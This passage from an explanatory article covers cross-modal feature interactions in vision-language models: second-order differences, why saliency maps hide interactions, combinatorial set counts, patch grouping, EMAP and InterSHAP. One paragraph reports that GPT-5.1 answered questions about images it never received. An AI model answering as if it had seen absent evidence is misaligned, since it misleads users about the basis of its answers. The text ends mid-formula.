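# Feature interactions in multimodal models: why their number grows combinatorially and how explanations cope

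## What it means for image and text features to interact

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, such as an image and a text, and computes a single output from them. In visual question answering, for example, the model receives a photo and a question about it and returns an answer. Other models score how well a caption fits a picture. In both tasks, the output can depend on combinations of image and text features. The color of a dog's fur affects the answer only when the question is about color, and the word "white" can't determine the output without the image of the dog. An explanation of the output therefore has to identify which combinations mattered.

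In an example from *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025), a photo shows one white dog and one brown dog, and the model correctly answers "no" to the question "Are both dogs white?" To explain that answer, *MultiSHAP* first divides the input into features, units that one can keep or remove. Each of the image's 49 square patches is a feature, and so is each token of the question (a word or piece of a word that the model takes as a unit). Every feature belongs to a modality, or kind of input, which here is either image or text.

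Masking a feature means replacing it with an uninformative stand-in to see how the output changes. Wang and Wang fill a masked patch with zeros and replace a masked word with a special mask token. The features left unmasked form the kept set, written S, and the value function v(S) gives the model's score for that set. For the dog question, v(S) is the model's raw score for the answer "no" when everything outside S is masked. For matching captions to photos, Wang and Wang use the model's similarity score for the caption and photo. For free text, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measure how probable the model's original wording remains after part of the input is removed. Each value of v requires one model call, meaning one run of the model on one masked input, and the number of possible kept sets doubles with every feature added.

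### Additive and interactive models

The simplest way to use an image and a text together is to score each separately and add the results. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its score has the form

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

where t is the text and v, in this formula only, is the image. The image then contributes the same amount whatever the text is, and the text contributes the same amount whatever the image is. A linear model over a joined list of image and text measurements is additive, and so is any average of an image-only model and a text-only model. Every model that does not fit this form contains cross-modal interaction. The definition works by exclusion, so it covers multiplication, a majority vote, an if-then rule and anything else that is not a sum.

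Additive models can be quite accurate, because many questions can be answered from one modality alone. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in a popular set of questions about pictures, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, without looking at the picture. To counter this, they collected a second, similar photo for each question, with a different answer. A text-only model gives the same answer for both photos, so it must get at least one wrong, but an additive model can still get both right because its image term can differ between them.

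A stricter design rules out additive models too. Each item of *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two questions with two photos, and, as *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes it, the answers alternate. Suppose question 1 has the answer "yes" for photo A and "no" for photo B, while question 2 has the reverse. Let m(q, p) be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" on question q and photo p. Getting all four right requires

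$$m(1,A) + m(2,B) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m(1,B) + m(2,A) < 0.$$

In an additive model, both sums contain the same terms, one for each question and one for each photo, so they are equal and the two conditions cannot both hold. The model can therefore get at most three of the four right. A model that gets all four right must have cross-modal interaction, though it may still rely on the question alone elsewhere. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that three LLaVA-family models lose 22 to 37 points of accuracy on these photos when the image contradicts their text-only answer.

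### The second-order difference

Additivity is a property of a whole model. To ask whether one particular image region and one particular word interact, one compares four scores. For features i and j and a kept set S that contains neither,

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Let i be the region with the brown dog and j the word "white", and keep everything else. The following scores for "no" are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. With both features the score is 0.80. With the region but not the word it is 0.20, with the word but not the region 0.15, and with neither 0.10. So the region by itself adds 0.10 and the word by itself adds 0.05. If the effects simply added up, both together would bring the score to 0.25. The actual score is 0.80, and the surplus is

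$$0.80 - 0.20 - 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55.$$

The interaction between an image region and a word is their joint effect on the model's output minus the sum of their separate effects. In an additive model, it is zero for every region and every word, because every term cancels in the subtraction.

The interaction in this example is cross-modal because its features come from two modalities. The same formula applies within one modality, such as to an interaction between two words. Kang and colleagues use the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" produce a positive meaning only as a pair. The number of features in an interaction is its order, so a pair has order two. An interaction of order three is the score with all three features, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single features, minus the score with none. This is the effect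 that no pair or single feature accounts for.

A positive difference usually indicates synergy, meaning that the two features achieve more together than their separate effects add up to. A negative one usually indicates redundancy, where either feature would have done the job, or conflict, where one cancels the other. The sign alone does not settle which, as these invented scores show:

| Case | Neither | Region only | Word only | Both | Difference |
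|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 | +0.55 |
| Redundancy | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| Conflict | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Redundant evidence against the answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.55 |

In the last row, each feature alone lowers the score almost as far as it can go, so adding the second has little further effect. This makes the difference positive even though there is no synergy. Reports of an interaction should therefore include the four scores.

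A negative interaction is not a sign of a mistake. For the dog photo, Wang and Wang found that negative interactions outweighed positive ones (46.64 against 32.74 in total) even though the model answered correctly. The brown dog had strong positive interactions with the question, and the white dog had negative ones. Wang and Wang interpret this as the model discounting evidence that might have favored "yes", which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

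The result also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a model is exactly additive in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability that it is wrong), with values of −3 for neither feature, −1 for each alone and 1 for both. As probabilities these are about 0.05, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.73, so the difference is 0.24 instead of zero. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the predicted risk, because scores computed on the risk itself would mix the model's interactions with an artifact of the exponential function. The difference also depends on S, because a word and a region may interact only when some third feature is present. A single score per pair therefore has to average over kept sets, and there is more than one defensible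 way to do that.

"Synergy" and "redundancy" are also terms in information theory, where they describe data rather than a model. In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), a photo of the noodle dish lor mee and a caption naming the dish are redundant because they carry the same information. A model trained on such pairs might ignore the caption completely, in which case its second-order difference would be zero even though the data are redundant.

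### What a single importance score leaves out

Most explanations give each feature one number. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heat map over an image, and words can be highlighted in a similar way. Such a display can mark both the brown dog and the word "white" as important without showing that they matter together.

The Shapley value, a widely used importance score, illustrates the loss. With two features, it is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the synergy example, the region adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, so its importance is 0.375. The importance of the word is 0.325. Suppose a second model scores 0.10 with neither feature, 0.475 with only the region, 0.425 with only the word and 0.80 with both. This model is additive, and its importance scores are also 0.375 and 0.325. The two models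 therefore have identical saliency maps, even though only the first depends on the combination, and does so heavily.

The Shapley value produces this result because it divides an interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out: half of 0.55 goes to the region and half to the word. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, prove a similar result for a related family of scores. They fit a model that contains only single-feature and pairwise effects, and show that the importance of feature i in that model equals

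$$e_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

where e_i is the feature's own effect, e_{i,j} is its interaction with feature j, and p is the probability of keeping any one feature when drawing masks at random. The formula also shows how a feature can disappear from a saliency map. If its own effect is zero and it has one interaction of +0.4 and another of −0.4, its importance is zero.

People seem to understand a model better when they see the interactions. In *MULTIVIZ*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked users to predict a model's answers to questions about pictures. Users who saw only the importance of features within each modality were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw cross-modal interactions were right 65% of the time. The gains on two other tasks were about 4 and 5 percentage points. These results are encouraging but limited, since each condition had only three users.

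Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that explanations made for one modality at a time systematically misrepresent multimodal models, and that researchers should stop relying on them. This position paper draws on illustrative cases and earlier work and does not measure how often such explanations mislead. Its main case is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One method highlights hazy areas of the lung, another highlights "cough" in the note, and a doctor concludes that the model used the image, when it may have relied on the note alone. In another case, a speaker's sarcastic tone drives a negative prediction even though the transcript contains positive words, and highlighting words in the transcript cannot show the effect of tone.

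Multimodal models may ignore images. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it had never received, and was more accurate than when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and found that the most common explanations used attention, the weights with which a model passes information between features. These explanations often missed interactions between modalities.

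The X-ray case supports a narrower conclusion than Agarwal draws. A model that ignores the image has no cross-modal interaction for an explanation to miss. Masking the whole image would expose the shortcut, and so would a saliency map computed by masking, because every patch would score zero. A heat map fails in this case if it isn't tied to changes in the output. Agarwal proposes three criteria for explanations. The first, which is close to this masking test, requires that if removing a modality changes the prediction, the explanation for that modality changes accordingly. The second requires that the highlighted parts of each modality suffice for the prediction and that removing them damages it. The third requires explanations to stay stable under small changes to any modality. These criteria are sensible, but a list of important patches and a separate list of important words could satisfy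 all three without linking any patch to any word.

Agarwal's conclusion also depends on the model. Swift and colleagues note that separate explanations for each modality remain valid if a model is additive. They studied four models that predict survival with glioma, a type of brain tumor, from tissue images and gene activity. They attributed only 3 to 5% of the predictions to interaction between the two. The study used one dataset of 575 patients and may have missed interactions inside the components that first process each input. Still, its result is a reason to test for cross-modal interaction before choosing an explanation.

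### Dual encoders and fused models

The design of a model determines where image and text can interact and how much computation it takes to measure their interaction. A dual encoder, such as CLIP, has one network for images and another for texts. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) writes the score of image a and text b as the dot product g(a)·h(b), which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Because of the multiplication, such a model is generally not additive, even though the two networks never exchange information.

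Moeller and colleagues start from the same four-score difference, with a black image r_a and a text r_b made of filler tokens as the masked inputs. For a dot product it factorizes:

$$[\,g(a) - g(r_a)\,] \cdot [\,h(b) - h(r_b)\,].$$

The same holds for a single patch and a single word. Their interaction is the change that the patch makes to the image vector, multiplied by the change that the word makes to the text vector. CLIP also scales each vector to length one, but it scales them separately, so the score still factorizes. Since the text cannot alter how the image network processes a patch, one can encode masked images and masked texts separately and then pair every image with every text. With 100 of each, 200 encoder runs yield 10,000 scores. Baniecki and colleagues use this to reduce computation.

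A fused model processes image and text features together in the same layers. Some fused models, as *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes, put both into one input stream for a shared network. Others use cross-attention, which updates the features of one modality using features of the other. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) names ViLBERT and LXMERT as early examples. Models that answer questions in free text usually feed encoded patches into a language model. In all of these, a word can change how the model processes a patch at many points, and no simple product describes the result. The encoded image may be reusable, but the layers that combine it with the text have to run again for every combination of masks.

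A fused design allows features to interact but doesn't guarantee that they will. Hessel and Lee warn that a model capable of using interactions may not learn to do so when simpler patterns suffice. One of the four glioma models is built to multiply its image and gene vectors, yet Swift and colleagues estimate its interaction share at only 3.7%.

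## Counting the candidate sets and choosing the features

Suppose an image has n features and the text that goes with it has m. A set of features either includes or leaves out each of them, so there are 2^(n+m) sets. That is the number of kept sets on which one could run the model. Apart from the empty set and the single features, it is also the number of sets whose members could interact. A cross-modal set needs at least one image feature and at least one text feature. The image has 2^n − 1 nonempty sets of features, the text has 2^m − 1, and any image set can combine with any text set. The number of cross-modal sets is therefore

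$$(2^n - 1)(2^m - 1).$$

With two patches and two words, for instance, there are 16 sets. Nine of them are cross-modal: four pairs, four triples and the set of all four features.

Most explanation methods start with small sets, so in practice it is more useful to count by order. The number of sets of order k with exactly a image features is

$$\binom{n}{a}\binom{m}{k-a},$$

which is the number of ways to choose a of the n image features, times the number of ways to choose the remaining k − a features from the text. The set is cross-modal if a lies between 1 and k − 1. To count all cross-modal sets of order k at once, one can take every set of that order and subtract those that stay within one modality:

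$$\binom{n+m}{k} - \binom{n}{k} - \binom{m}{k}.$$

For pairs this is simply nm.

Baniecki and colleagues count the pairs for a text of 30 tokens and an image of 196 patches, the 14×14 grid used by the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The table extends their count to sets of three and four.

| Order | Image only | Text only | Cross-modal | All sets | Cross-modal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,110 | 435 | 5,880 | 25,425 | 23% |
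| 3 | 1,235,780 | 4,060 | 658,560 | 1,898,400 | 35% |
| 4 | 59,626,385 | 27,405 | 46,182,010 | 105,835,800 | 44% |

Of the cross-modal triples, 573,300 combine two patches with one token and 85,260 combine one patch with two tokens. Larger sets are less likely to draw all their members from one modality, so the cross-modal share rises with the order, and cross-modal sets are the majority from order five on. Only about one in a billion of all 2^226 sets are limited to one modality.

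Calculating a pair's interaction takes four scores, but pairs share most of their scores. Covering every pair, with all other features masked, takes one call with no features kept, 226 calls with one kept and 25,425 calls with two kept. At an assumed ten calls per second, these 25,652 calls take 43 minutes. Adding all the triples takes more than two days, and adding all the sets of four takes about four months. Running the model on every set would take roughly 10^68 calls, which is infeasible at any speed.

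The 43 minutes is only enough to measure each pair's interaction in one setting, with all other features masked. An interaction can change depending on which other features are visible, so a fair average needs many more calls. Baniecki and colleagues used up to 2^21 scores, about two million, to explain a single image and caption, and they measured interactions only up to pairs.

### Does a second modality make the problem harder?

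Hessel and Lee describe feature interactions as "combinatorially more challenging" in multimodal models than in models with one modality. They say this in passing, without deriving it, while distinguishing their work from a method that searches for a small set of features that determines the prediction.

The remark is wrong if the number of features is the same. A text-only model that reads 226 tokens also has 2^226 sets and 25,425 pairs. Kang and colleagues describe the same growth for language models without images, where listing all interactions up to order d among n features takes on the order of n^d steps. They put the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 features, and many film reviews have more words than that. The growth depends on the total number of features, not on whether they are patches or words.

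The multimodal problem can even be smaller if only cross-modal pairs are of interest. There are nm of these, which for 226 features is at most 113 × 113 = 12,769, about half of all pairs. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 5,880, less than a quarter of all pairs.

The remark holds for a different comparison, between a text alone and the same text with an image. Since 2^(n+m) = 2^n × 2^m, a second modality multiplies the number of sets. Adding 30 tokens to an image multiplies the number by 2^30, about a billion, and adding 196 patches to a text multiplies it by about 10^59. Adding 196 words would have the same effect, but people rarely add that many to a short question, whereas they often attach images. Hessel and Lee probably had this comparison in mind, and their remark is fair as a practical observation.

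Explaining each modality separately replaces the product with a sum. For eight image features and six text features, this leaves 2^8 + 2^6 − 1 = 319 sets to consider instead of 16,384, but the 16,065 omitted sets are exactly the cross-modal ones. This part of Agarwal's objection to separate explanations follows from counting alone.

A dual encoder can encode masked images and masked texts separately, so it needs far fewer encoder runs than there are image-text combinations. In the example with eight and six features, 2^8 + 2^6 = 320 encoder runs produce all 16,384 scores. With 196 patches, the computation is still impossible because the image alone requires 2^196 runs, and adding the text makes it only slightly harder.

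### How many features current models take in

CLIP's 196 patches are few by current standards. Claude processes an image in blocks of 28×28 pixels and counts each block as one visual token, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. An image of 1000×1000 pixels has 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens, and the newer models accept up to 4,784 per image. Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 uses blocks of 48×48 pixels and lets the user cap the number of tokens at one of five values from 70 to 1,120, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A square image at the highest setting becomes a 33×33 grid, which gives the 1,089 tokens that *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) lists for the model. The table shows how these token counts affect the number of pairs if the text still has 30 tokens.

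| Image | Image tokens | Cross-modal pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 196 | 5,880 | 25,425 |
| Gemma 4, square image, highest setting | 1,089 | 32,670 | 625,521 |
| Claude, 1000×1000 pixels | 1,296 | 38,880 | 878,475 |
| Claude, largest image | 4,784 | 143,520 | 11,584,891 |

The number of cross-modal pairs grows in proportion to the number of image tokens, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of image tokens, because most of the new pairs join two patches of the same image. Leaving out the within-modality pairs therefore shortens the list by a factor of four for CLIP and 81 for the largest Claude image.

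Adding a ten-second audio clip to an image and a 30-token text makes the number of cross-modal pairs almost ten times as large. Google's *Media resolution* guide for Gemini developers gives about 1,120 tokens for an image by default and 25 tokens for each second of audio. At those rates, there are 33,600 image-text pairs, 280,000 image-audio pairs and 7,500 text-audio pairs.

One way to shorten the list is to give the model a smaller image. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which measures how far models rely on the wording of a question, does this for three families of models by repeatedly halving the longer side of each image until that side is at most 160 pixels. But a model may behave differently on a smaller image. When the Gemma team lowered the cap from 1,120 tokens to 280, the largest Gemma 4 model fell from 92.0 to 82.8 on questions about infographics, and the 12-billion-parameter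 model fell from 88.4 to 58.7. On a broad set of academic questions with images, the largest model lost only about one point. An explanation computed on the small image describes how the model treats that image, so one should at least check that the full-size image gives the same answer. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* also measures accuracy on the reduced images, so its explanations and accuracy figures describe the same inputs.

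### Masking larger blocks

The safer option is to leave the image as it is and mask several image patches together. The model still receives the image at full resolution, and only the explanation becomes coarser. If each feature is a square of s×s pixels, an image of H×W pixels has HW/s² features, so doubling s divides the number of features by four. Masking ViT-B/16's patches in blocks of 2×2 reduces 196 features to 49. With 30 text tokens, the number of cross-modal pairs falls from 5,880 to 1,470, which is few enough to evaluate, but there are still 2^79 sets (about 6 × 10^23), far too many for an exhaustive search.

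CLIP also comes in a version with 49 patches, ViT-B/32, but that is a separate model, so explaining it is of little help in understanding ViT-B/16. Baniecki and colleagues found that their explanations predicted the model's scores less well when there were more patches. This is another reason to prefer fewer features, although the models they compared differ in more than the number of patches.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* goes further and groups neighboring patches into about 16 blocks. To get the side of each block, it divides the number of patches by 16, takes the square root and rounds the result. A grid of 36×36 patches becomes 16 blocks of 9×9. The grouping is meant to keep the two modalities balanced, since a question may have only a dozen tokens while the image has hundreds of patches. Each example then takes 1,500 model calls.

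The result hardly depended on block size. Across groupings with 12 to about 71 image features, the ranking of examples by their reliance on language stayed almost identical (rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991). This is reassuring for anyone who wants one number per example, but it doesn't show that explanations of particular pairs would be equally stable, because a total can stay the same while its parts change.

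### Objects and phrases

Square blocks ignore what is in the picture, so a block may contain half of a dog and some grass, and the dog may be spread over five blocks. Behjati and Henderson (2025), in *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions*, point out that a single patch means nothing to the human eye and that a single token often has no counterpart in the image. They trained a model to group caption tokens and match the groups with objects, and the learned groups closely resembled phrases that describe something visible. They wanted to build a better model, not an explanation method, but the result supports using phrases as text features. At the very least, one should rejoin the pieces of a split word.

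With 8 objects and 6 phrases there are 2^14 = 16,384 sets, and testing them all takes 27 minutes at ten model calls per second. These calls give the exact interaction for each of the 48 cross-modal pairs and for every larger set, whichever other features are kept. Later steps therefore don't depend on the important sets being small or few. Each further feature doubles the number of calls, so 20 features take about a million, which is roughly the limit for an exhaustive test.

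One way to divide an image along its visible boundaries is to use superpixels, which are groups of neighboring pixels with a similar color or texture. The usual algorithm, SLIC, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for color and two for position, and clusters the points. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that this typically reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions. Although that is no fewer than 196 patches, the regions follow the edges of objects, so they can later be merged into whole objects.

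Segmentation models find objects more directly. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) computes the importance of image segments for a model's answers. It replaces an older segmentation method, which gave noisy and inconsistent regions on real-world photos, with newer ones such as SAM and SAM2. One option combines SAM2 with a detector that finds objects from a text description. This is convenient for explaining an answer because the nouns in the question can serve as the description, but it assumes that the model relied on the objects those nouns name. If the model recognized a beach from the color of the light, for example, the nouns in the question won't lead the segmenter to that cue.

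The segments shouldn't overlap, and they should cover the whole image. Any part the segmenter leaves out should become a background feature, because otherwise it stays visible in every model call and its contribution is never measured. The right segment size also depends on the question. For "Are both dogs white?", each dog should be its own feature, but for a question about a collar, the collar should be separate from the dog.

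The coarsest choice is one feature for the whole image and one for the whole text. This leaves four possible sets of kept features and a single cross-modal pair, which can show that the image and text interact but not which parts of them do. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier model, I²MoE, which has separate components for synergy and redundancy but condenses each modality into one vector before passing it to them. The paper instead passes the individual patches and tokens to these components, so one can trace an interaction to particular pairs.

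### From coarse to fine

The group size can vary within one search. A coarse-to-fine search first tests a few large groups, then splits those with strong interactions and tests their parts. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) describes an image encoder whose grouping would suit such a search. The encoder starts with 196 superpixels and merges similar ones into 64, then 32, then 16 segments.

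Suppose the search starts with those 16 segments and a 30-token text divided into 6 phrases, which gives 96 cross-modal pairs. If the strong pairs involve three segments and two phrases, the second round splits only these, into about 12 superpixels per segment and 5 tokens per phrase, which gives 36 × 10 = 360 pairs. In total the search tests 456 pairs instead of 5,880. This resembles screening features by their individual importance, except that the choice of what to split depends on the strength of interactions.

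Kang and colleagues mention earlier methods for long texts that work this way, scoring paragraphs first and then sentences or words, but those methods measure only the importance of single features, not interactions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) does something similar for images. It gives the example of a photo in which two pixels belong to a phone and a third does not. The ordinary Shapley value treats all three alike. O-Shap uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for features that come in groups. While it compares the parts of one object, it keeps every other object either fully visible or fully hidden.

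This restriction greatly reduces the number of kept sets to test. With 8 objects of 8 parts each, there are 2^64 possible kept sets, about 1.8 × 10^19. For the parts of one object, the Owen value needs 2^7 combinations of the other objects times 2^8 combinations of the object's own parts, or 32,768 kept sets. For all eight objects, it needs at most 262,144. But it never tests half of one object together with half of another. O-Shap also requires the small segments to fit inside the large ones, so that the levels are consistent. The Owen value scores the importance of single features, but the same restriction on kept sets would also work for interactions between a word and the parts of an object.

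### What merging hides

When features are always kept or masked together, an explanation cannot separate their interactions from the effect of the group. If "never fails" is treated as one phrase, the explanation shows that the phrase has a positive effect, but not that the model had to combine two negative words to produce it. This loss may be acceptable when the question is about cross-modal interaction. Grouping also makes it impossible to tell which feature in the group was responsible for the effect.

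A less obvious problem is that interactions can cancel. Merge two patches a and b into a group G, and let j be a word. From the four scores, the interaction between the group and the word works out as

$$\Delta_{Gj}(S) = \Delta_{aj}(S) + \Delta_{bj}(S \cup \{a\}).$$

The group's score is the word's interaction with the first patch plus its interaction with the second patch once the first is visible. If these are +0.4 and −0.4, the group scores zero, and a coarse-to-fine search drops it without splitting it. This could easily happen with the photo of the two dogs, where Wang and Wang found positive interactions between the question and the brown dog and negative ones with the white dog. A segment containing both dogs might appear irrelevant to a question about them. Coarse-to-fine search therefore assumes that strong interactions inside a group do not cancel. Splitting a few of the rejected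 groups as well would partially check this and take little compute.

Merging patches can, however, reveal interactions that testing single patches would miss. Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model about a photo of a dog playing with a basketball. They found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, but negative ones between different parts of the dog. They interpreted the negative interactions as redundancy, meaning that the model can recognize the dog from some of its parts. Redundancy can hide an interaction from a patch-by-patch test. Suppose the score is 0.80 whenever the word "dog" and at least one patch of the dog are visible, and 0.10 otherwise. Masking a single patch while the rest of the dog stays visible doesn't change the score, so every patch has an interaction of zero with the word, even though the whole dog, masked as one feature, has an interaction of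 0.70.

This interaction is a pair when the features are objects, but when they are patches it is a high-order interaction involving all the patches of the dog, and a search limited to pairs could miss it. The choice of features therefore determines which interactions involve few features and take less computation to find. Two explanations of the same prediction can differ simply because one used patches and the other used objects, so an explanation should always describe the features it used.

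## Measuring how much a prediction depends on image and text together

An additive model has no cross-modal interactions of any order, so it makes sense to measure how far a model departs from additivity before searching the roughly 10^68 sets in the CLIP example. The methods in this section treat the whole image as one unit and the whole text as another. This avoids a combinatorial search, but it cannot show which image region interacts with which word.

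### The closest additive model

The test that Hessel and Lee propose, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), compares a model with the additive model whose scores come closest to its own. It takes N examples, each consisting of an image and its text, and needs only the model's scores:

1. Score every text with every image, including pairs that don't belong together. This gives an N×N grid with one row per text and one column per image.
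2. Average each row, which gives a text's typical score across all images.
3. Average each column, which gives an image's typical score across all texts.
4. For each original pair, add its row average and its column average, then subtract the average of the whole grid, which would otherwise count twice.

Suppose two texts and two images produce these scores, with the original pairs on the diagonal:

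$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The row and column averages are both 2.5 and 1.5, and the overall average is 2. The first pair therefore gets 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 3, and the second gets 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. The model's scores were 4 and 2, so an interaction between image and text accounts for 1 point of each. In a 2×2 grid, this remainder is always a quarter of the second-order difference, which here is 4 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 4.

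One formula in the paper adds the overall average instead of subtracting it, which would give 7 and 5. The paper's algorithm and worked example both subtract it, and only subtraction leaves an additive model unchanged.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model fits the whole grid with a smaller squared error. The squared remainders also measure how much image and text interact in the model. In the example, the four scores differ from their average by 2, −1, −1 and 0, and the squares sum to 6. The remainders are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 4, so interaction accounts for two thirds of the variation. As with any interaction score, the result depends on the scale used. Hessel and Lee use the model's raw scores, before any conversion to probabilities.

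With 500 examples, EMAP needs 250,000 scores, which take about seven hours at ten model calls per second. Doubling the number of examples quadruples the number of scores. For a dual encoder, 1,000 encoder runs are enough. When a test set is too large, Hessel and Lee recommend repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 examples.

### What EMAP found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on a task that no additive model can solve. They drew two random lists of numbers and transformed one into an "image" and the other into a "text". The task was to predict whether the dot product of the original lists was positive. A support vector machine that could multiply features got 99.6% right, while its additive version got 49.4%, no better than guessing.

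They then tested LXMERT, a fused model, on VQA2 and GQA, two sets of questions about pictures that were meant to require both the image and the text. Replacing the model with its additive version lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The additive versions still beat always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, and did about as well as models that read only the question.

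The results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. The table compares a linear model, which is additive, with the best interactive model and that model's additive version.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its additive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: author's intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
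| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and text | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and text | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether image and text add to each other | Weighted F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, first dataset | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, second dataset | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

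Only the first Twitter task shows a clear loss, of 2.4 points. The last row shows why comparing two models is a poor test of interaction. The interactive model beats the linear one by 4.8 points, but its additive version keeps almost the whole gain, so the improvement must come from better processing of each modality by itself, not from combining image and text.

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the table is little evidence of how today's models would handle the same posts. The method and the warning about model comparisons still apply.

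A small loss of accuracy does not prove that a model is additive. Suppose a score is 1 when the image shows a dog and the text asks about a dog, and 0 in the other three cases. The second-order difference is 1, so the image and text interact. The additive version gives 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the others, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it makes the same decisions. Hessel and Lee report that additive models can reproduce the decisions of 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one binary image feature and one binary text feature. With three binary features per modality, they sampled over five million random logical functions and found none that an additive model could match perfectly.

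Accuracy is the right measure of whether a model benefits from interaction. Explaining a score requires the remainders, which are what is left after subtracting the separate contributions of image and text, because a model can depend heavily on combinations that never change its answer.

### Are mismatched pairs a fair test?

Pairing every image with every text in a set of 500 examples gives 250,000 pairs, of which 249,500 are mismatched. A question about the color of two dogs may be paired with a photo of a bridge. The model may never have been trained on anything like this, and its score may be close to arbitrary, but EMAP still includes that score in its averages. EMAP could therefore measure an interaction that appears only on nonsensical inputs.

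The mismatched pairs are necessary, though, because if every image and every text occurs only once, an additive model can reproduce all the original scores exactly by giving each text the score of its pair and each image zero. Detecting an interaction requires pairing the same text with different images. Hessel and Lee also point out that Friedman and Hooker, whose statistical work they build on, argue for averaging over all images rather than only those likely to accompany a given text.

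The objection is still a good reason to choose the examples carefully. If the grid contains only similar photos and questions of the same type, most combinations make sense. The *NaturalBench* items described earlier are ideal because both questions fit both photos, so all four pairs are natural inputs. A result from such a grid applies only to inputs of that kind, but those are usually the inputs one wants to explain.

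### Splitting a single prediction

EMAP also gives a remainder for each example, so researchers can find the predictions that depend most on interaction. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) explains the additive and interaction parts of a prediction separately. In the 2×2 example, the first prediction, 4, consists of an additive part of 3 and an interaction part of 1. *DIME* masks pieces of the image or words of the text, recalculates both parts each time, and fits a simple linear model to each part. The models' weights show which pieces and words matter to each part.

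This is more informative than a single heat map. If the brown dog matters only to the interaction part, the model is using it in combination with the question. But *DIME* still produces one list of patches and one list of words. If two objects and two words all matter to the interaction part, the lists don't show which object interacts with which word.

*DIME* also requires many model calls. The additive contribution of a masked image is its average score over a set of reference texts, so the model has to score every masked image with every reference text. With 1,000 masked images and 100 reference texts, explaining one prediction takes 100,000 calls.

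A check that takes less compute applies EMAP's arithmetic to a single example, using a grid whose rows are masked versions of the text and whose columns are masked versions of the image. With fifty of each, it takes 2,500 model calls and uses no unrelated photos. If there is no cross-modal interaction, every remainder is zero. Zero remainders prove that there is no interaction only if the grid covers all possible masks. On a random sample of masks, they are good evidence but not proof. The masked inputs may be unnatural too, but a later search for interactions would use the same kind of input.

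### InterSHAP: the share due to interaction

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, propose InterSHAP, which expresses interaction as a share of the model's total behavior. Swift and colleagues used this measure for the glioma models. InterSHAP masks whole modalities. For one example with an image and a text, its formula simplifies to

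$$\frac{|\Delta|}{|\Delta| + |e_{\text{image}}| + |e_{\text{text}}|}$$

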